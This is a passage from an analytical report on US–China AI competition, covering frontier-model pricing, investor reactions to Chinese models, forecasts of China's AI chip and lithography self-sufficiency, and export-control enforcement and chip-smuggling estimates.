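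This suggests that people who need translations see little reason to change models. But translation is less than 1 percent of the work in the data, and many users were still adopting each model during the year the researchers tracked it, which could hide a later decline. When the researchers compared different models, translation buyers also seemed to value ability about as much as buyers of legal work did.

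Office work also has a ceiling, but models haven't reached it. In Epoch AI's November 2026 test, even the newest models fell short of the standard expected of its employees. A country with better models will therefore keep an advantage in office work until the follower's models are reliable enough to use without constant checking. That may happen soon for forms and routine letters, but it could take much longer for research plans, and some of the best plans may have no ceiling.

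Some dangerous abilities also have ceilings. A model either can or can't guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, and much of the harm may come from crossing that threshold. If so, a frontier developer's early lead gives governments time to prepare, but it won't stop the ability from spreading to developers with small budgets.

### Where a small edge decides

It once took a specialised computer to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and now any cheap smartphone could do it. More compute no longer helps a chess program beat humans, but it can still decide a match against another program.

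A standard formula for predicting who wins a game gives each player a strength, γ, and player 1 beats player 2 with probability γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂). A program twice as strong as its opponent therefore wins two games in three, however good both are. Studies of several board games found that a program's strength rises as a power of its training compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the stronger program's advantage may fade as both sides approach perfect play, since neither can then improve.

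Cyber conflict partly resembles this. An attacker needs to find a flaw before the defender fixes it, so being slightly better or faster can decide the outcome. But a given piece of software has a limited number of flaws, and two very capable models might both find nearly all of them. The weaker side's old, well-tested systems would then be fairly safe, but its new ones would be less so because it has had less time to check them. The number of targets a country can attack at once has no such limit and depends on how many agents it can run.

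In trading, the first firm to notice a mispriced share takes most of the profit, and a firm whose model detects it a second later may earn nothing. A compute lead could be very valuable here for as long as it lasts, even if the models differ only slightly. But the profit comes largely from other traders, so the leading country gains much more than the world does.

Some rewards from research go only to whoever is first, but others are shared. A patent goes to the first to file, so a small lead can be enough to win one. But once a laboratory publishes a result, every country can learn from it, including those whose models could never have found it. A country that is behind may therefore miss out on the licence fees and still get much of the benefit.

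Weapons are the hardest case to classify. If two countries' drones fight each other, the side with the better guidance system may win nearly every time. A country that only wants to deter an invasion needs to be able to do unacceptable damage, and weapons a generation behind might be enough for that. A compute lead would then matter more for winning wars than for starting or preventing them, unless it let the leading country disable the other's weapons altogether.

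### How quickly buyers leave a leading model

If good-enough AI is spreading, frontier developers should find it hard to charge extra for being ahead. Prices have fallen. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was cutting the price of one model by 80 percent and another by 20 percent, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned increase. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) described another round in September, when OpenAI halved the cost of two model lines for its top business customers and Anthropic released a model that cost about 40 percent less to run than its predecessor.

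Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given level of ability falls by about 70 percent a year. Most of the decline comes from new models that offer more ability for the same money, because developers rarely change the price of a model already on sale. A frontier model typically loses half its share of OpenRouter revenue within twelve weeks and about 96 percent within a year. Newer models from rival companies take four-fifths of the lost share.

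The market grew so fast, however, that a typical frontier model earned only 8 percent less after a year than at the start. A developer's skill also outlasts any one model, though the researchers estimate that the ability it carries over into its next models loses 40 to 50 percent of its value a year. A company can therefore lose its lead with one model and regain it with the next, but it keeps that lead only while it continues to invest.

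Closed models from four American companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, handled 62 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 and 23 percent in July, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by Marco Taboga of Italy's central bank. Their volume nearly tripled over those six months, but the total grew almost eightfold.

The four companies' share of revenue is probably much larger than their 23 percent share of tokens. In mid-2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. If those prices still held in July 2026 and all other traffic went to open models, the four companies would have received about 70 percent of the revenue.

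Many buyers evidently think the difference is worth paying for. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a model priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. Users tended to choose closed models for more valuable tasks and open models for cheap, high-volume ones. This is roughly what we would expect if better models stop helping with some uses but not others, although buyers also pay for reliability, legal guarantees and the convenience of not switching.

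OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch models, so these figures probably overstate how fast large companies change them. But Taboga mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

### Do open models reduce the leaders' revenue?

Open models can hold prices down even when few customers use them, because sellers have to offer a better deal to customers who can credibly threaten to leave. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's V3, which was broadly comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o at about a twentieth of the price. Patience (2026), an industry analyst, likewise argues in the newsletter *Edition 15* that open models needn't win market share to set the price.

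One estimate based on mid-2025 data was that moving more work to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the world economy. That is almost as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at the start of 2026. Their revenue then more than tripled in eight months, so any losses to open models were much smaller than the growth in demand. Patience reported in October that Anthropic's growth was still fast but slowing. If cheap models eventually stopped that growth, they would also reduce the investment that sustains the American lead in chips.

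Taboga thinks open models move profits around the industry without eliminating them. When free software spread in the 1990s, companies that sold competing products suffered, but others made money from hosting, support and the software built on top. Customers of American AI companies similarly pay for coding tools, connections to company data and someone to hold responsible if things go wrong, as well as for the model itself.

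### How investors reacted to R1 and Kimi K3

The stock market's reactions to two Chinese models suggest that investors changed their minds about what such models threaten. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent between 24 and 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. R1 cost less than a tenth as much to use as OpenAI's comparable model, and DeepSeek reported very low training costs. Investors apparently concluded that the world would need fewer chips.

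The prediction that cheaper AI would reduce demand for chips was wrong, at least between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, when Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion. Lower prices led people to use much more AI, and newer models used more tokens for each task.

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the broad American market fell by 1.5 percent, as much as it had after R1, but Nvidia fell only 4.6 percent. Two other Chinese developers fell the most, Z.ai by 35 percent and MiniMax by 17 percent. K3 was nearly as good as the best American models, but it wasn't especially cheap. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, compared with $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $640 for xAI's slightly weaker Grok 4.5. Investors seem to have seen K3 mainly as a new competitor for companies that had little to sell besides a model.

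Other news affected both weeks, including company earnings and, in 2026, renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so the models can't explain all of these movements.

Bond prices are even harder to interpret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) looked at 47 model releases and found that long-term American interest rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around open ones. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to lead more companies to borrow to invest in it. The releases may also have coincided with other news.

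A follower can catch up in ability and still be unable to serve everyone who wants to use its model. Within days of launching K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand.

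## When could China make enough AI chips of its own?

China can't count on buying enough chips abroad to end shortages like Moonshot's, so it is trying to make its own. It could plausibly supply most of its home market by the early 2030s. It will probably depend on some foreign machines or materials until the late 2030s, and it is very unlikely to match Nvidia's output this decade. Forecasts seem to contradict each other partly because people use "self-sufficiency" for all three goals.

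### What the forecasts measure

The most optimistic forecasts are about supplying the home market. According to the hardware news site Wccftech, the research firm Bernstein thinks China's supply of AI chips could pass domestic demand by 2028. The underlying figures are available only second-hand, from a forum post by gotodistance in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, which puts supply at $91 billion, or 104 percent of the $88 billion demand. In a report of its own, Bernstein expected Chinese firms' share of the home market to rise from 17 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2027.

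A country can reach 104 percent and still have few chips. Epoch AI guesses that Huawei's best chip of 2026 costs about $20,000. At that price, $91 billion buys around 4.5 million chips, with the computing power of 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s in 2028. Chinese chips will provide more computing power per dollar by then, but even if they provided three times as much, China's total would be only about 7 percent of Nvidia's.

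Chinese demand for AI chips is also hard to estimate. Morgan Stanley, as reported by Index.vn, expects China to make 76 percent of the AI processors it uses by 2030, but in a market worth only $51 billion. That would be $39 billion of Chinese chips, less than half of what Bernstein expects for 2028.

Goldman Sachs has made two forecasts that people often quote together. The older one, described in Li's *Where has China's push for chip self-reliance taken it?* (2026), is that Chinese suppliers will meet 37 percent of the country's chip demand by value in 2030, up from 14 percent in 2024. It covers every kind of chip, including those in cars and washing machines, so it is a poor guide to AI chips. The newer one, from August 2026, covers only wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print chips) made with 7-nanometre or more advanced processes. Goldman expects China to need 619,000 of these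 a month in 2035 and to make 410,000, according to Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026). That would be a shortfall of 34 percent, down from 92 percent in 2025. Caixin's *China's Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026) attributes the improvement to AI demand, which is speeding up investment in Chinese factories.

Goldman expects China to still have a large shortage seven years after Bernstein expects it to have a small surplus. Goldman's forecast counts wafers for AI, phones and other products, while Bernstein's is in dollars.

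Making chips with no foreign inputs is a much stricter goal. Oxford Economics expects lithography, photoresist (the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern) and very pure silicon wafers to remain obstacles. Market-share figures don't account for foreign inputs. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, counts as Chinese, but analysts who took one apart found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

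| Forecast | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, second-hand | AI chip supply as a share of home demand, in dollars | 104% in 2028 |
| Morgan Stanley | Home-made share of AI processors | 76% in 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs, older | Home-made share of all chips, by value | 37% in 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Home-made share of advanced wafers needed | 66% in 2035 |
| Epoch AI | Huawei's computing output as a share of Nvidia's, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | about 1% in 2028 |

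The comparison with Nvidia matters most for ranking countries by compute, because a country that supplies its whole home market is safe from a cut-off but can still be far behind.

### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

In a September 2026 study, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production from the memory it can get. The median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. The average Nvidia chip is also six to seven times as powerful. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's chips total 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei reaches only 6 percent.

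| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Mostly foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, if Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

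That figure leaves out the 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. Huawei could make about 990,000 chips with Chinese memory in 2026, counting both the 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM. At half an H100 each, they come to roughly 500,000 H100e, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output. But its slower memory makes the 950PR a poor choice for much AI work, and Huawei's published plans to 2029 don't include more chips like it.

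The comparison also leaves out other chip designers in both countries. Epoch AI assumes that Cambricon, Alibaba and others will get 25 to 35 percent of the HBM from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, so all Chinese designers together might produce about one and a half times as much as Huawei alone. The American total excludes chips designed by Google and Amazon.

Nvidia's lead over Huawei is expected to depend less on memory supply over time and more on how much computing power its chips get from that memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which makes a total gap of nearly 200-fold. By 2028 Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to 9-fold, which would leave a total gap of about 100-fold.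 If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply that year, it would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

Huawei's output compares better with Nvidia's when measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic. By that measure, its output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. This is arguably the fairer comparison for running AI agents, because memory speed often limits how fast they run.

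Epoch AI also worked out a deliberately optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese factories devote 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year. Even if Nvidia's production stopped growing in 2028, it would be about seven times Huawei's. If Nvidia kept growing at the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026 to 2028, it would make over 400 million H100e in 2030, and Huawei would make 3 or 4 percent as many.

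In the optimistic case, Huawei's output grows from about 1 million H100e in 2028 to perhaps 15 million in 2030, or almost fourfold a year. Nvidia's is expected to grow about twofold a year. If both rates continued, Huawei would catch up around 2035. Factories rarely keep growing fourfold a year once they are large, so 2035 is closer to the earliest imaginable date than to a forecast. Still, we can't infer the gap in 2040 from the gap in 2030.

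### Memory, processors, packaging and software

CXMT is only beginning to mass-produce HBM, which consists of thinned memory chips stacked and connected vertically. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Goldman Sachs thinks CXMT could meet 40 percent of Chinese HBM demand by 2028, while staying two to three generations behind Samsung and SK Hynix.

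The latest news is less encouraging for China. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. But Huawei was shipping what it calls its own HBM, without naming the manufacturer. China is further along than it looks if the supplier is Chinese, but if the memory is foreign, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is too high.

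SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's processors. It has no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each pass adds cost and another chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

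Many of SMIC's chips also fail. Goldman puts its yield, the share of chips that work, at 23 percent in 2026, rising to 50 percent in 2030. Defects fall roughly evenly across a wafer, so a large chip is more likely to contain one. That is probably why Huawei cut the area of each processor from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. The smaller processors leave the new flagship with only two-thirds of the old one's computing power by Epoch AI's measure, a loss Huawei accepted to depend less on TSMC.

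SMIC's volume is a smaller problem than its quality. A standard wafer has room for about 140 processors of 400 square millimetres. At a 23 percent yield, about 32 of them work, which is enough for 16 Ascend 950s at two processors each. Making all the 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 67,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* gives a much lower starting point of under 20,000 a month and a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Even the lower capacity would be enough to make all the 950s in four months, although phone chips and other designers' chips also require wafers.

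After SMIC prints the processors, they have to be joined to memory in a single package. Huawei wants the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be four times as powerful as the 950, but SMIC's next process will fit in only about 20 percent more transistors. Most of the remaining improvement has to come from putting more silicon in each package. If each part had a 99 percent chance of being attached correctly, a package with ten parts would work 90 percent of the time and one with twenty parts 82 percent, and every failure wastes all the good parts inside. Bernstein thought packaging and processor capacity were the main limits in 2025, when Huawei still had plenty of foreign memory. They could become the main limits again if CXMT solves the memory problem.

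Software is probably the easiest of these problems to fix, because fixing it doesn't require banned machines. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has a twelve-year head start over Huawei's CANN, which developers call unstable and badly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Software makes a large difference even on identical hardware. In one SemiAnalysis test, the same Nvidia machine produced almost five times as many tokens with one serving program as with another.

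Chinese developers now have a strong reason to find and report CANN's faults, since they can't get all the Nvidia chips they want. Huawei has published much of CANN's code and designed the 950 to support CUDA's programming style.

### Very large machines and stacked chips

If each chip is weak, Huawei can connect more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, will link up to 8,192. On paper, one SuperPoD matches about 17 racks of Nvidia's B300s. A version with 15,488 chips should follow in late 2027.

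In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to every other at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do that with thousands of chips, so it arranges them in layers, with 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole machine. Nearby chips communicate quickly, but data for a distant chip crosses links that many others share. This could suit models that split their work among many small "experts", because the messages between them are tiny. Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well the full machine performs.

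Linking chips also doesn't create any. All the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill 39 SuperPoDs.

Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another. This fits more transistors into the same area without a finer printing process, and it shortens some of the wires between them. Huawei is starting with phone chips, and it reports that the first stacked version, in 2026, has 54 percent more transistors per unit of area. The first stacked Ascend should come in 2030, and by 2031 Huawei hopes to reach the density of a 1.4-nanometre process.

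Phone chips are much easier to stack than AI chips. If 70 percent of phone-sized chips work, both layers will work in about half of all two-layer stacks. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of very large AI chips would work, and only about 1 percent of two-layer stacks made from them. AI chips also produce far more heat. But the Chinese memory maker YMTC already bonds layers together in its products, and export controls don't explicitly cover most of the bonding tools. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these tools, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent by the fourth quarter.

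Nvidia plans to stack processors too, starting in 2028 with a 1.6-nanometre process. Stacking may therefore keep Huawei from falling further behind in the 2030s, but Huawei would catch up only if it were better at stacking than TSMC.

### How long it might take to replace ASML's machines

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a government laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had reverse-engineered it using parts from older ASML machines. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The project's biggest problem was the mirrors, which ASML gets from the German firm Zeiss.

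Going from a first working chip to making millions takes a long time. ASML built its first prototype EUV machine in 2001, and chipmakers sold the first chips made with its EUV machines in 2019. If China took the same 18 years from its 2025 prototype, it would sell its first chips made with its own EUV machines in 2043.

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written with The Substrate, makes this kind of comparison more carefully. It uses two methods to forecast when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use. One adds the time the world industry needed to the date when China began. For EUV, the industry took 23 years, from the founding of a research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5-nanometre production in 2020. China's start could be 2015, when a national plan made EUV a goal, or 2021, when Huawei and others began serious work, so this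 method gives a range of 2038 to 2044.

The other way is to compare China's current machine, the Shenzhen prototype, with the early ASML machines it resembles. ASML shipped those demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before that same 5-nanometre production.

| Method | DUV machines good enough for 7 nm | EUV machines good enough for 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Time the industry took | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
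| Closest old ASML machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

Analysts at the bank UBS reached a similar view in September 2026. They judged China to be about where ASML was in 2004 and thought it unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that they based this on patents for light sources and lasers. Patents are a rough guide to such a secret project because its engineers may not file them. The UBS and AI Futures Project estimates also both rely on ASML's history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

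China could well be faster than ASML. It knows which approach worked, whereas ASML spent time on xenon before it settled on tin droplets as its light source. China also has former ASML employees, stolen documents and a government that doesn't need a quick profit. AI may speed up the design work too. If all this halved the 12 to 14 years, commercial production would begin in 2031 or 2032.

But ASML had partners that China lacks. Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf were already the best in the world in their fields, and TSMC's engineers tested the machines in the world's most advanced factories. Chinese firms supply less than 1 percent of the photoresist that China uses for even the older DUV processes. One missing part can hold up the whole machine, so I don't expect commercial EUV production in China much before the late 2030s.

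China is closer to making its own DUV machines. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reported in July 2026 that a state-owned company, Aishengna, had begun making immersion machines, which project light through water to print finer patterns. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. By comparison, China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or about 45 a year. Aishengna's machines still need testing, and JP Morgan analysts cautioned that making a few machines is very different from making ones that run reliably for thousands of wafers.

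UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines in two to five years, between 2028 and 2031. The AI Futures Project gives later dates, partly because it forecasts a harder milestone, when a chipmaker uses such machines commercially at 7 nanometres. These machines wouldn't make Huawei's chips any denser, since SMIC already has ASML's immersion machines, but they would let SMIC keep expanding if the Netherlands blocked all sales to it.

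### Is China moving faster than these estimates suggest?

Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal, and Epoch AI estimates the same number. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate China's market for AI servers as Nvidia retreated. *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (Irish Times, 2026) reported that Huawei aims to make Ascend chips able to run every AI model. Huawei's sales claims are therefore believable, but Epoch AI's calculation already includes them.

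The Ascend 960, which Huawei plans for 2027, should double the 950's performance. That would make it roughly equal to the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Plans for data centres with Chinese chips are getting much larger. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes a reported DeepSeek plan to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. These would provide about 81,000 H100e of computing power, as much as Huawei's existing site at Horinger. The plan would take half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so either DeepSeek will wait a while for its chips or Huawei is making more than Epoch AI thinks.

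James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, reports that Beijing wants 80 percent of the chips in the planned grid to be Chinese and warns that the 2028 timetable could run into the limits of Chinese production. At Horinger's cost of $79,000 per H100e, $295 billion would pay for about 3.7 million H100e, of which 3 million would have to be Chinese. Huawei would need three years at its 2028 rate to supply those 3 million using only Chinese HBM.

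China's official target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops for the entire country, which equals about 10 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would make more than that in 2030 alone. Chinese planners apparently don't expect that case, or they have set a target they are sure to beat.

Few leading models have been trained on Chinese chips so far. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first large model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, came out in January 2024. Chinese developers have used domestic chips more since then, but Epoch AI finds that they still choose Nvidia when they can.

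Chinese AI companies may benefit from Huawei's chips even without training on them. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to run finished models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Since running models takes most of the compute, even mediocre Chinese chips could relieve much of the shortage.

### Did denial speed up China's chip industry?

The clearest evidence that export controls have helped Chinese toolmakers comes from lithography. China founded SMEE in 2002 to build DUV machines, but state support alone produced very little that chipmakers wanted. SMEE showed a 90-nanometre machine in 2011 and has sold almost none. As long as chipmakers could buy from ASML, they had no reason to risk their production on a worse machine. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to use a home-grown one. By 2025 SMIC was testing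 a machine from Yuliangsheng, a company with links to Huawei. Export controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they need to find out what is wrong with their machines.

Other equipment shows a similar change. YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the controls hit it in 2022, and it is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools. But the trend began before the broad controls of October 2022. Chinese firms' share of the country's chipmaking equipment rose from 5 percent in 2018 to 20 percent in 2023. The earlier growth may still be partly due to denial, because Washington had already restricted Huawei in 2019.

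Market shares exaggerate the effect. If Chinese companies buy 20 domestic chips and 80 foreign ones, and a ban removes 60 of the foreign ones, the domestic share rises from 20 to 50 percent with no increase in production. Some of the rise that Bernstein forecasts is of this kind, and Bernstein says local firms gained because they weren't competing with the best foreign chips.

Denial has also reduced what China can make now. People involved in the EUV project told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Without the restrictions, Huawei could still order processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and would have far more computing power to sell.

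I think denial has brought forward the date when China can do without foreign suppliers and pushed back the date when it might match Nvidia's output. Whether China ends up with more chips than it would have had in an open market depends on how good its own factories become. According to Epoch AI's numbers, it can't have more before 2030.

Some of the new industry would survive the end of the controls. SMIC would keep its working machines, and Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a licence. Given Epoch AI's findings about developers, these buyers may be responding to pressure from Beijing more than following their own preference.

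### How earlier forecasts turned out

China has fallen well short of its official chip targets. Beijing aimed to meet 70 percent of the country's chip needs domestically by 2025, but Goldman estimated that it met 14 percent in 2024. CXMT planned to mass-produce a modern type of HBM in the first half of 2026, and Downing reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November.

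Foreign analysts, by contrast, have underestimated China's progress. SMIC surprised many of them in 2023 when a 7-nanometre chip it had made turned up in a Huawei phone. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, but the Shenzhen prototype was already producing light. China also began producing DUV machines in 2026, a year before the earliest date the Financial Times had reported.

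Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, noted that Huawei was aiming to make 400,000 Ascend chips that year and suggested it might make fewer. Epoch AI now thinks it made 800,000. Much of the difference came from foreign processors and memory that Huawei had stockpiled, so the forecast underestimated how many chips China would get, but not how well China could make them. Blablová and Rahman were too optimistic about memory speed, where they thought Chinese chips might match Western ones within a generation. The Ascend 950DT's memory is half as fast as that of Nvidia's B300 and less than a fifth as fast as Rubin's.

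Goldman Sachs now expects China to invest $82 billion a year in chipmaking by 2030, 79 percent more than the bank forecast a year earlier.

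## How well does compute denial hold up in practice?

Until China's new factories produce at scale, its supply of AI chips depends largely on how well the United States enforces its export controls and how long it keeps them. Enforcement has been weak, and smuggled chips probably made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. The United States kept its lead despite the smuggling, but a change of policy could shrink that lead much faster than smuggling has, and Washington has changed its policy several times since 2022.

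### Four years of changing rules

| Date | What changed | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US bans sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100 | Tighter |
| October 2023 | The US extends the controls to weaker chips and to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | The US restricts high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration drops in May | None |
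| April 2025 | The US requires licences for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | The US allows H20 sales again, but Beijing restricts imports | Little change |
| January 2026 | The US starts reviewing H200 exports case by case | Looser on paper |
| August 2026 | Beijing admits the first H200s | Slightly looser |
| November 2026 | The US restricts rented chips, and Nvidia stops shipping H200s | Tighter |

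The Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers, had the widest reach and the least effect. According to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and the Trump administration abandoned it that month. But the text remained in the regulations until November 2026, and exporters weren't sure which parts still applied. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of the controls, had to issue guidance confirming that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences under the 2023 rules (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5*, 2026).

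The H200 is the most powerful AI chip that Washington has cleared for China. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the United States. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China or Hong Kong. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

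By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. Later that month Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

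These two figures are hard to reconcile. Assuming an H200 costs $30,000, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 of them, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Either the count is too high or Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of the sales.

### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts this with his testimony to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, when he said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

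Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about 3 percent of the world's compute. The top of its 90 percent interval is 1.6 million, which would be more than half of China's compute.

Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways and combined the results. One method starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100e went missing or left for China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some shipments may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median guess is that investigators detect a quarter of the trade. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

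The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI used ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and roughly 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying 75 sellers by 1,600 chips, which are near the middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so the 2024 total would be around 146,000. Its full calculation gave a median of 700,000 H100e over both years.

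The detection rate is the least reliable number. Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and varying it across its range of 10 to 80 percent could change the first estimate eightfold. Two alleged cases also account for almost 90 percent of the 282,000. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, but they explicitly trace only $510 million of it to China in the indictment. ChinaTalk separately estimated 452,000 H100e, but this is only a weak check because both groups took the method of counting sellers from an earlier CNAS study.

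*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That would be 1.2 million H100s at 1.25 kilowatts each, or more H100-equivalents if many of the chips were newer, more efficient models. This figure doesn't contradict Epoch AI's, since it seems to include most of 2026.

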